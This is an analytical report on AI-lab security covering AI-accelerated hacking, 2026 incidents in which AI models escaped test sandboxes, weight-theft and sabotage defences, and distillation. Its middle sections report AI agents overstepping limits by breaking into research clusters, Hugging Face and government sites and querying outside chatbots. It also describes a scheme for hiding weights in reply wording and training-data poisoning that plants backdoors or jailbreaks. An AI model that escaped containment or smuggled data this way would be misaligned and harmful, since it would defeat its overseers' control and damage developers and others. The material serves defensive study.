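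### Criminals with better tools

A stock of unpublished software flaws, or zero-days, used to be one of the main things that separated an intelligence service from a criminal gang. Such flaws have become much easier to find. According to Anthropic figures cited in Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the American think tank CSIS, large technology firms using Anthropic's Mythos model were finding zero-days five to ten times as fast as before, and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of the model's release.

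Those firms wanted to fix the flaws, and for the first two months only about fifty organisations had access to Mythos. But the same models can also exploit the flaws they find, and Surnow mentions reports that unauthorised people had already used Mythos. Steffenson, of Idaho National Laboratory, writes in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI can put capabilities that once required a state's resources "in far more hands". This is one expert's judgement, but it fits the Hacktron case, in which a small firm used Claude to get into OpenAI.

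Attackers are also getting faster at exploiting publicly known flaws. Surnow reports that the time from a flaw's disclosure to a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Surnow doesn't explain the method, and the drop may partly reflect a change in which flaws were counted, so the direction is easier to believe than the size. If the 2026 figure is even roughly right, a company that installs updates monthly can be exposed for weeks.

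In October 2026 attackers tried to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites, before fixes were released. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but these stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. In 2026 a security team called Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks on two flaws that were more than a decade old and told the foundation that maintains PHP. The foundation released fixes on 21 October, but several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*.

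These flaws made mass hacking of websites possible, but it did not happen. Nine days after the fixes came out, Whittaker described it as "largely averted". Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell*, a newsletter article, that operators took many sites offline as a precaution, so the outages don't show that those sites were hacked. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*, The Next Web). By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted. That is hard to settle, because the precautions may be why so little happened.

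Installing updates promptly can't protect anyone in the hours before an update exists. Limiting the number of systems an attacker can reach helps more during that time. Steffenson recommends this for infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, whose operators would work out which functions must not fail, then redesign the system so that no attack over a network can cause the worst failures. As analysts, tools and constant monitoring become more expensive, a one-time redesign looks cheaper by comparison. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company's most valuable machines, in which case some of the isolation that RAND recommended for defending against states would be worth the money against criminals too.

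AI doesn't give criminals a state's other advantages, such as legal cover and intercepted communications, so the security baseline should rise most for attacks that rely only on software.

### Whether criminals are catching up with states

States can use AI too, so a higher baseline reduces the added cost only if the gap between criminals and states is narrowing. Majumdar and Chavan's model illustrates this. If a company starts with no defences and both kinds of effort cost one unit, deterring an attacker with motive θ costs 2√θ. AI raises θ because it finds usable flaws faster and more cheaply. The numbers below are invented.

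| Case | Gang's θ | State's θ | Cost of deterring the gang | Cost of deterring both | Added cost | Routine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 100 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| AI helps both attackers equally | 16 | 400 | 8 | 40 | 32 | 20% |
| AI helps only the gang | 36 | 100 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| AI helps both equally, and finding flaws costs the defender a quarter as much | 16 | 400 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 20% |

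When AI helps both attackers equally, the company's spending on routine security doubles, but so does the added cost. The added cost falls only in the third case, where the gang catches up with the other attacker.

Criminals may be catching up with intelligence services in software attacks. The services already had skilled staff and a stock of unfixed flaws, so AI adds less to what they can do. Their stock also loses value whenever somebody finds and fixes a flaw in it. But a state can afford far more computing power than a gang, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

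The last case matters more for AI developers than for most firms. Surnow expects small and foreign companies to have trouble getting the best models for their own defence, but a developer can use its strongest model before anyone else has it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. By making defence cheaper, this could cancel much of the rise in baseline security requirements.

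### Models that reached outside systems

Developers test a model's hacking skills by asking it to break into practice computers, often with its usual safeguards switched off. The model works in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to keep it from affecting anything outside the test. This containment failed several times in 2026.

The best-known failure came in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models that were looking for the answers to a test reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. They gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is access a foreign spy would also want. Earlier that month, they had also knocked an internal service offline. Some staff had noticed odd behaviour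 in late May, but the alert that uncovered the incident came only on 19 July.

Booth (2026) noted at the time, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the immediate damage was limited. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

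Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration. A test environment run by an outside partner had internet access that neither company knew about, and the instructions told the models they had none. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the episode, and a separate one at the UK AI Security Institute, as a failure of both operational security and the models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

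OpenAI's models got past their isolation, while at Anthropic the isolation was missing. Both companies had a security problem that would have existed even if no foreign government had taken an interest in them.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI introduced stronger sandboxes, separated risky work from the internet and other internal networks, reduced accounts' permanent permissions, and began collecting better security logs. It also tightened access to model weights. Meanwhile, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

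On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access still sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training again. It resumed in October after barring internet access for the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the new barriers.

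Anthropic similarly added real-time monitoring, hardened its sandboxes and put stricter controls on training, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

These measures look likely to last. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented containment during research as the first layer of the company's approach to safety. OpenAI wrote in August that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) being monitored. Slower research is one of the main drawbacks people expect from defending against states, and OpenAI accepted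 some delay just to keep control of its own models.

### Keeping a model in and a spy out

Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft SL5 standard, count misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as "a distinct form of insider threat". Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences against such models "substantially overlap" with those against states. The draft has no measures specific to misaligned models yet, so this is a general judgement, but it is a plausible one for at least three kinds of defence:

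- **Isolation.** A network connection can give a spy a way in and a model a way out. Removing it deals with both.
- **Access limits.** If an account can reach only what its task requires, it is of little use to a spy who has stolen the password or to an AI agent that has found it.
- **Outbound monitoring.** Anyone who copies the weights has to move terabytes of data out of the building. An alarm on unusual outgoing traffic can catch this whether a person or a model is responsible.

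Containing a model requires tighter control of small messages than protecting its weights does. A cap on outgoing traffic seriously hinders a thief who wants the weights, but a model can do harm with a short message. The September queries to a chatbot would easily have fitted under a cap designed to slow the theft of terabytes of data.

Containing a model and protecting its weights from theft also require barriers in different places. A sandbox encloses the computer that runs a model's actions, while the weights are normally on other machines. Sealing the sandbox helps keep the model away from the weights, but it doesn't stop a spy who gets in through an engineer's laptop. The SL5 draft puts one barrier around the whole air-gapped development network and another around the machines that hold the weights. AI-run experiments take place inside the first barrier but outside the second. Barring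 models in training from the internet provides only part of this protection. It also does little for copies of the weights that serve customers, since those have to stay connected.

The monitoring for which OpenAI uses so much computing power overlaps even less. It examines a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and it can't read a human spy's reasoning in the same way. It might catch a spy who worked through the company's own AI agents, but otherwise most of that 20 percent protects against models rather than states.

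### Where the overlap ends

Unlike an outside attacker, a model is already inside the company's systems, and it needs computing power, tools and some permissions to do useful work. An air gap won't stop it from covertly sabotaging the research it is helping with. In some ways a model is easier to guard against than a dishonest employee, because the company can record everything it does and switch it off. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, though it improved that monitoring with hindsight.

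The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* argues that robust containment will probably take years to build and that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security. If so, the security companies need is rising faster than the security they have, and the backlog of overdue work, which distorts any baseline based on current practice, will grow.

Companies have no routine reason to build shielded rooms, or to vet staff as an intelligence service would, to protect against AI-equipped criminals or misbehaving models. AI hasn't obviously made it much easier for a gang to read a machine's stray signals or recruit an insider, and the 2026 incidents happened over computer networks. The SL5 draft does include "autonomy threats" among the threats that affect building requirements, so containing much more capable models might one day justify some of these requirements. For now,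 nearly all the cost of shielding and deep vetting still comes from defending against states.

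## Defences against theft of model weights, compared with ordinary security

Stealing a model's weights takes several steps. The thief first has to get into the company's network, perhaps by tricking an employee into typing a password on a fake website. The employee's account probably can't open the weights, so the thief has to gain more permissions, find a machine that holds a copy, and find a way to read it. The thief then has to move terabytes of data out of the network before anyone stops the transfer. A dishonest employee may start with some of the permissions but still has to get the data out.

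Defences that act early in this sequence protect everything on the network, including customer data and email, so most companies have ordinary reasons to buy them. Those near the end are more likely to protect only the weights.

The table places the main measures RAND recommends up to SL3 along this sequence. The last column shows whether a software company with no weights to protect would adopt each measure to satisfy customers and auditors and to keep out ordinary criminals. These answers are judgements, and a bank might well be stricter than a software firm.

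| Step | Defence | Measures up to SL2 | What SL3 adds | Does routine security call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Login and device security | Hardware login keys for sensitive systems | Only devices that meet the security policy can join the network | Yes |
| Getting in | Software updates | Within 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems | Critical updates within 2 and 7 days | Yes |
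| Gaining permissions | Least privilege | Regular removal of permissions nobody needs | Expiring access, and a cap on how many people can use the weights directly | Weaker form |
| Finding a copy | Fewer copies | Weights on servers only, with searches for stray copies | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Weaker form |
| Reading the weights | Code review | Secure development standards | Two people approve every change to sensitive code | Weaker form |
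| Reading the weights | Restricted interfaces | None | Researchers can't read the weights file directly | No |
| Reading the weights | Encryption in storage and transit | Strong encryption, with keys in a separate system | Nothing further | Yes |
| Reading the weights | Encryption in use | None | None (it first appears at SL4) | No |
| Getting the file out | Monitoring | Logs that nobody can edit | Automatic alarms and human spot checks | Yes |
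| Getting the file out | Outbound bandwidth limits | None | A cap on output for some researchers | No |
| Every step | Insider controls | Security training | Background checks, and repeated screening of people with access | Weaker form |

Where the answer is "weaker form" or "no", developers need the extra protection because their weights are valuable. Little of it is specifically for defending against states, since SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders. The main exception is encrypting weights while they are in use.

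### Getting in

At SL1, RAND accepts a password plus a code from a text message or an app, but a fake website can collect both the password and the code. SL2 requires a hardware key, which won't work on a fake site, and employees must use it again for any sensitive action more than about a minute after their last login.

Securing devices matters as much as securing passwords. The break-in at LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of any computer it is plugged into. At SL3, even printers and thermostats must meet the security policy before joining the network.

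Any company with customer data needs these defences, so protecting weights adds almost nothing to their cost. But the defences sometimes fail, and RAND says a company at SL3 has to assume that attackers have access it doesn't expect. SL3 therefore requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system passes only if both hold.

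### From an ordinary account to the weights

Companies already restrict customer data to the accounts that need it (least privilege), but they rarely cap the number of people with access. At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. It also suggests giving no outside supplier access. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless the company drastically cut the number of authorised people, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic.

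A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a forgotten copy on a research server can defeat excellent security everywhere else. Keeping track of copies is a familiar idea, because privacy law already gives companies a reason to keep track of personal data. SL3 goes further. The company may keep separate copies for training, research and customers, but several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new one. The weights also need machines that the company doesn't share with a cloud provider's other customers, and these probably cost more than standard rented servers.

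A thief who can't open the file of weights may be able to change a program that has access to it. Most software companies review code changes, mainly to catch mistakes, but an engineer in a hurry can sometimes skip the review. SL3 requires two people to approve each change, with no way to bypass them. The reviewers also need to understand machine learning. For example, a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone who calls it often enough can collect all of them.

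The restricted interfaces are less familiar to ordinary businesses. At SL3, RAND would let researchers work with the weights in three ways. They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. They can run any code they like on a machine that limits how much data comes out. Or they can work freely on a computer with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or remove storage devices. Many existing tools for debugging models or studying their internals give the user full access to the weights, so a company that wants SL3 has to rebuild these tools or move the work into the isolated room. This hinders research even at SL3, which is well below the levels meant to stop a state.

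All these limits also restrict dishonest employees, and insider controls add checks on the people themselves. SL3 calls for background checks on all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also asks companies to make it easy to report worrying behaviour. RAND supports this with a Defense Department report, which found that people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of the cases in which American courts convicted an employee of taking data. Ordinary security includes a weaker form of vetting, since many employers check a candidate's background once. The higher security levels call for vetting by the standards of an intelligence service.

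Monitoring covers every stage of a theft, but it is especially useful near the end, when a large transfer should stand out. At SL3 the company uses automated tools to look for unusual traffic and staff to check a sample of the activity around the weights. It can also place a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, so that opening it sets off an alarm, though many experts think such traps don't work. A company needs most of this equipment and staff anyway to catch extortionists, but to protect weights it must add rules about them and perhaps hire more people. RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen, or 5 percent of all staff if that is more.

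### How long it takes to copy 8 terabytes

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the connection speed. An 8-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bytes, or 6.4 × 10¹³ bits. At 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying it takes 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours. At 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief may not need all 8 terabytes. Models often still work fairly well when each weight is stored in 4 bits, so a usable copy of a model with 16-bit weights could be a quarter of the size. In some designs, part of the model might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

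| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (8 TB) | A quarter (2 TB) | A tenth (0.8 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 18 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts | 13 years | 3.3 years | 16 months |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 2,300 years | 570 years | 230 years |

The last two limits are RAND's examples for researchers at SL3. The third row assumes that the thief controls all 50 accounts, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 7.5 percent of the weights, although RAND suggests a total of less than 1 percent.

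A bandwidth limit mainly gives the security team more time to notice the theft, 93 days instead of 18 hours. The extra time doesn't help if nobody is looking for signs of theft. If the theft takes years, the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it.

Ordinary businesses have little use for a limit on how fast data can leave their networks because the data they protect is small. A database with a kilobyte on each of a million customers takes up a gigabyte, which a thief could copy out in 17 minutes at 1 megabyte per second. Ordinary security therefore has to keep thieves from reaching the data, while a company whose model weights are very large can also protect them by limiting outbound traffic.

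The limit on outgoing data hardly affects a service that sends out short text. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a mid-sized model on a busy machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips wrote about 6,000 tokens per second. A token is about four characters, so this is 24 kilobytes per second, and a limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow the text from about forty such machines. Much tighter limits would be a problem. At SL4, RAND suggests letting out about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, which for an 8-terabyte model is only 13 kilobytes per second.

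Research is different because researchers have good reasons to move the weights themselves. During training, a company regularly saves the model's state in files called checkpoints, which it may want to send to another site to continue the work. Sending an 8-terabyte checkpoint takes about 11 minutes at 100 gigabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabyte per second. The company can keep the work at one site, which limits the chips it can use, or open a fast link that a thief might also use. It can also open the link only for approved transfers, but then researchers have to wait for approval.

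The experts whom RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do severe harm. Part of the reason may be that the first group was thinking of customer services and the second of research.

### Checking replies for hidden data

A busy service sends out so much text that a thief could hide the weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has taken over the machines that run a model for customers. The attacker encodes the weights in the wording of replies, for example by using "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects and decodes the replies. If the service sent out 1 terabyte a day and the attacker could use all of it, stealing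 an 8-terabyte model would take eight days. A filter that looks for strange text would miss a careful attacker, because the replies read normally.

The defence relies on how a language model chooses its words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using a random number generated from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the choice and will usually get the same token. Small rounding differences between runs occasionally change the result, but in the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues they left more than one possible token in only about 2 percent of positions.

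The company therefore records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate, well-protected server takes a random sample of these records, runs each reply through the same model and works out how likely each token was, given the seed. A reply with a hidden message contains tokens that the seed would almost never have produced. To avoid detection, the attacker can use only the few positions where rounding differences could have led to more than one token. If 2 percent of positions offer two options, the attacker can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if any token were allowed.

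Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the method cut the amount of hidden data an attacker could send undetected to less than 0.5 percent of what it had been, making theft at least 200 times slower. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. By the same arithmetic, an 8-terabyte model would take over four years, though a tenth of it would take only about five months. These figures assume the fastest theft possible, so a real one would probably take longer.

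The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01, but the main text gives 0.01 percent, which is a hundred times lower. An innocent reply of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one such reply in twenty would contain any at the lower rate. The lower figure is probably right, since the paper plots the rate in percent. Even so, a large service would produce far too many alarms to investigate one by one, so the security team would have to look for patterns across users or machines.

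Checking a reply takes less computing power than writing it, because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token. Rinberg and colleagues put the difference at three to five times for short texts, so checking every reply would take very roughly a fifth to a third as much computing power as the service itself, and checking one in a hundred would take less than half a percent. A small sample can be enough to catch a careless thief. If 1 percent of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. These are estimates, as the paper doesn't report the cost of running the whole system on a commercial service.

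The method also assumes that the attacker does not control the checking server, cannot alter the records, cannot predict which replies the server will check, and has no other way to get the weights out, such as varying the timing of replies. The experiments did not cover the use of a small model to draft text for a larger one, which commercial services often do. A company using the method would still need to protect the rest of its network, because an engineer's laptop could provide an easier route to the weights.

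Routine security doesn't require this kind of check, but the check also catches ordinary faults, such as a software error that makes a model's answers worse. A company that wants to monitor the quality of its service could therefore share part of the cost.

### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder or a cloud provider's administrator with enough control of the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents much of this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted except inside the chip that processes them. The hardware releases the key only after verifying which software is running.

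Confidential computing can slow the model down, and recent measurements of the slowdown differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested Nvidia's H100 chip. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200.

| Test | Chip and task | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, running models | 4–8% less output |
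| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100, running two models | 18% and 21% less output, and replies take 21–30% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models with well-adjusted software | 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models with standard software | 30–40% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% in most tests, 24% in one |

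The B200 results suggest why the figures vary so much. The calculations inside the chip run at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips and from the extra 12 microseconds or so needed to send each command to the chip. Software that bundles hundreds of commands avoids most of that extra time. In one series of tests, the loss also fell as replies got longer, from 14 percent at 256 tokens to about 1 percent at 2,048. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they also report the high ones.

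The overhead of confidential computing can therefore be a few percent when running models on the latest chips, if the company has good engineers. The overhead is higher for training, and the 10 to 13 percent figure was measured on a single machine. The largest training runs use many machines, and in the system Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential computing blocked direct transfers between chips in different machines. They didn't measure the overhead of the indirect route, so the figure for a large training run could be considerably higher.

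These speed tests don't measure how much security a company gets in return for any slowdown. In 2024 RAND noted that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. Its experts still agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was an important next step.

Encryption in use protects customers' prompts as well as model weights. RAND introduces it at SL4, which would make it an expense of defending against states. But a hospital or bank may want its data hidden from the cloud provider, and if enough customers ask for this, the company will buy the hardware and adapt the software anyway. Encryption in use would then be routine when serving customers, though in training it would still mainly protect the weights.

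### Distillation

A rival can also distil a model without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned about this and named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. When the White House made a similar accusation earlier in the year, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported.

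Weight security does almost nothing to stop a customer from training another model on a model's replies. A billion tokens is about 4 gigabytes of text, which would pass through a limit of 1 megabyte per second in just over an hour. Checking replies against their seeds doesn't help either, because the replies are genuine. Confidential computing hides the weights from the people who run the machines, but the customer still gets the replies.

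Some of the monitoring in SL3 does help, since RAND asks companies to look for unusual numbers of queries and to block attempts at distillation. But limits on individual accounts are not enough. Anthropic alleged that three of the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which needn't look suspicious for a business customer, so the company providing the model has to notice that many accounts are acting together. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest hiding the probabilities behind each answer and giving users less control over how the model picks its words, which makes the service less useful to honest customers.

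It is also hard to tell from requests alone whether someone is distilling a model or using it as an ordinary customer. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the major AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Flash models, and that outside researchers use the technique too.

Most of the cost of stopping distillation is an ordinary business expense. Online businesses already fight fake accounts, and an AI company loses sales if a rival offers a cheap imitation of its model. But distillation also affects the value of protecting weights. According to Axios, a White House memo in April said that distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. If so, a state that can distil a model has less reason to steal it, and the last few improvements in weight security may be worth less than they seem. The imitation may still be worse than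 the original, though, and the rival has to pay to train it.

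## Defences against remote sabotage, and where they differ from defences against theft

A saboteur, unlike a thief, doesn't have to get terabytes of weights out of a company's network. A command only a few bytes long can waste a week of training by changing one number in a settings file. Limiting outbound bandwidth therefore does nothing against sabotage. Encrypting the weights doesn't help much either, because an attacker can delete or scramble a file without being able to read it.

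Most saboteurs, like thieves, have to get into the network and gain permissions, so defences against those steps work against both. The main exception is an attacker who corrupts public data and waits for the company to collect it.

### What a saboteur can attack

There seems to be no public case of a state sabotaging a leading AI project, so the recovery times below are rough estimates based on accidents and how the equipment works. Training loss measures a model's errors and falls when training goes well.

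| Target | What the attacker needs | How the damage shows | Likely recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public text or code the company will collect, or access to its private data | Lower test scores, or nothing until a trigger appears | Weeks or months if the company has to retrain the model |
| Code and training settings | An engineer's account, or a dishonest employee | A crash, or a slightly worse model | Hours after a crash; longer if nobody noticed the change |
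| Stored weights | Permission to write to the storage | A failed file check, or a jump in training loss | Hours with a clean copy; the whole training run without one |
| Chips and firmware | Control of the machines, or a corrupted update from a supplier | Frequent failures, or wrong results with no error message | Minutes to swap one machine; months to replace thousands |
| Power and cooling controls | Access to the building's control network | Chips slow down or switch off | Hours for a restart; months if equipment breaks |

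Poisoning public data requires the least access. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which malicious documents in the training text planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Planting the backdoor took 250 documents at every model size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

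Filtering the data gives limited protection. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, calculate that if a filter catches 99.9 percent of the poisoned data, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is still less than 0.0003 percent of the 100 trillion training tokens they assume for a leading model. The calculation is only a rough guide, because such a model would be far larger than any in the experiments.

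At least one person has poisoned a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules.

Both examples planted a hidden behaviour, whereas a state that wanted to slow a rival would need to make the rival's model less capable. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning that makes a model less capable is relatively easy to catch, because it shows up in ordinary tests. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, an article about research at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, treats the 250-document result as evidence that poisoning is a cheap form of sabotage, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. According to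 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody has yet established how feasible it is to tamper with models in practice, and some researchers expect security measures to be enough.

To change code or training settings, an attacker usually needs an employee's account or help. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), the company claimed that the intern had tampered with code in June and July, out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, and that the damage was limited to one research project. If this is true, a junior employee disrupted training in both months without any of a state's tools.

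Tampering with stored weights is easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne point out that random changes make the loss jump, which the company can detect by comparing it with the loss it recorded when it saved the file. They worry more about an attacker who trains a corrupted model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit is altered, can reveal the swap. This works well for finished models, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

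Chips run built-in software called firmware. An attacker who alters it can disable a chip permanently, or hide malicious code that survives when the company reinstalls everything else. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require, in their draft SL5 standard, that AI chips reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sabotaging a cluster by making its chips fail more often, or by disrupting the software that handles faulty ones. The extra failures could look accidental, because large clusters break down often even without an attacker. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a cluster with tens of thousands of AI chips has a 91 percent chance of a breakdown in any three hours.

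A saboteur can also attack a data centre's power or cooling instead of its computers. The densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, and the chips have to slow down or switch off soon after it stops. The Maryland and Sandia researchers' model includes cyberattacks on power and cooling controls, which leave less evidence of who was responsible than a physical strike would. But the model is qualitative, so it doesn't show how likely such attacks are to work. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres. The hackers got into its systems and financial data, and Lee writes that the incident affected a data centre's power and operations. The attackers were criminals, but a state could also attack a data centre through its supplier.

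The best-known attack on industrial controls is Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a USB stick. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing operators recordings of normal readings.

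A data centre's pumps and power equipment depend on controllers similar to those Stuxnet attacked at Natanz. An attacker who copied Stuxnet's method could try to overheat the chips while operators saw normal temperatures. This would be harder to hide than at Natanz, because AI chips have their own temperature sensors. The monitoring system described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) detects an overheated chip in about ten seconds.

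### Defences that already exist, and defences specific to sabotage

The table compares the main defences by what they help against.

| Defence | Theft | Accidents | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login security, least privilege, monitoring | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Two-person approval of code changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outbound bandwidth limits | Yes | No | No |
| Checkpoints and backups | No, they add copies to steal | Yes | Yes, if the attacker can't reach them |
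| Detection of faulty chips | No | Yes | Partly |
| Spare machines, power and cooling | No | Yes | Partly |
| Proof of where data and code came from | Little | A little | Yes |
| Repeated runs on a separate system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated building controls | Little | Little | Yes |

Login security, least-privilege access, monitoring and code review also protect against sabotage, so a company that has bought them to stop theft gets that protection at no extra cost.

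Checkpoints, fault detection and spare machines exist because large training runs often break down. ByteDance's system detects most common failures within a minute, while the standard software takes about ten minutes to time out when a machine stops responding. On the 504 chips studied in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an average failure caused 0.98 hours of lost time, and reloading the saved state took another 33 minutes.

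Replacing a failed machine without restarting the whole job is faster than restarting from a checkpoint. In the tests reported in *PHOENIX* (2026), replacement took about 30 seconds. Restarting took 150 seconds, and the job then had to repeat any work done since the last save, which in one simulated failure was 2,366 steps, or about 82 minutes. But replacement restores the most recent state, so if an attacker has already corrupted that state, the company still needs an older checkpoint.

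Companies have commercial reasons to pay for these defences. Lee mentions a five-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in 2021 that cost $34 million in revenue. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the market protects availability well for this reason but neglects integrity. If they are right, routine security protects a company better against sabotage that stops its machines than against sabotage that corrupts its models. Even the protection against stoppages has limits, because companies plan spare capacity for the few machines that normally fail together, and an attacker may disable thousands at once.

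Three kinds of defence are more specific to sabotage. One is to prove where data and code came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source of every document and every change to it, and keeping datasets on storage that nobody can overwrite. They also recommend periodically planting known malicious samples in the data to check that the filters still catch them. The SL5 draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a physically separate area until it passes automatic screening, with people reviewing what the software flags.

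These records show where a document came from but not whether it is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes vetting all the outside data and models an organisation uses as impractical for any single organisation. The records are more useful after an attack, when the company has to find the poisoned documents and work out which models were trained on them.

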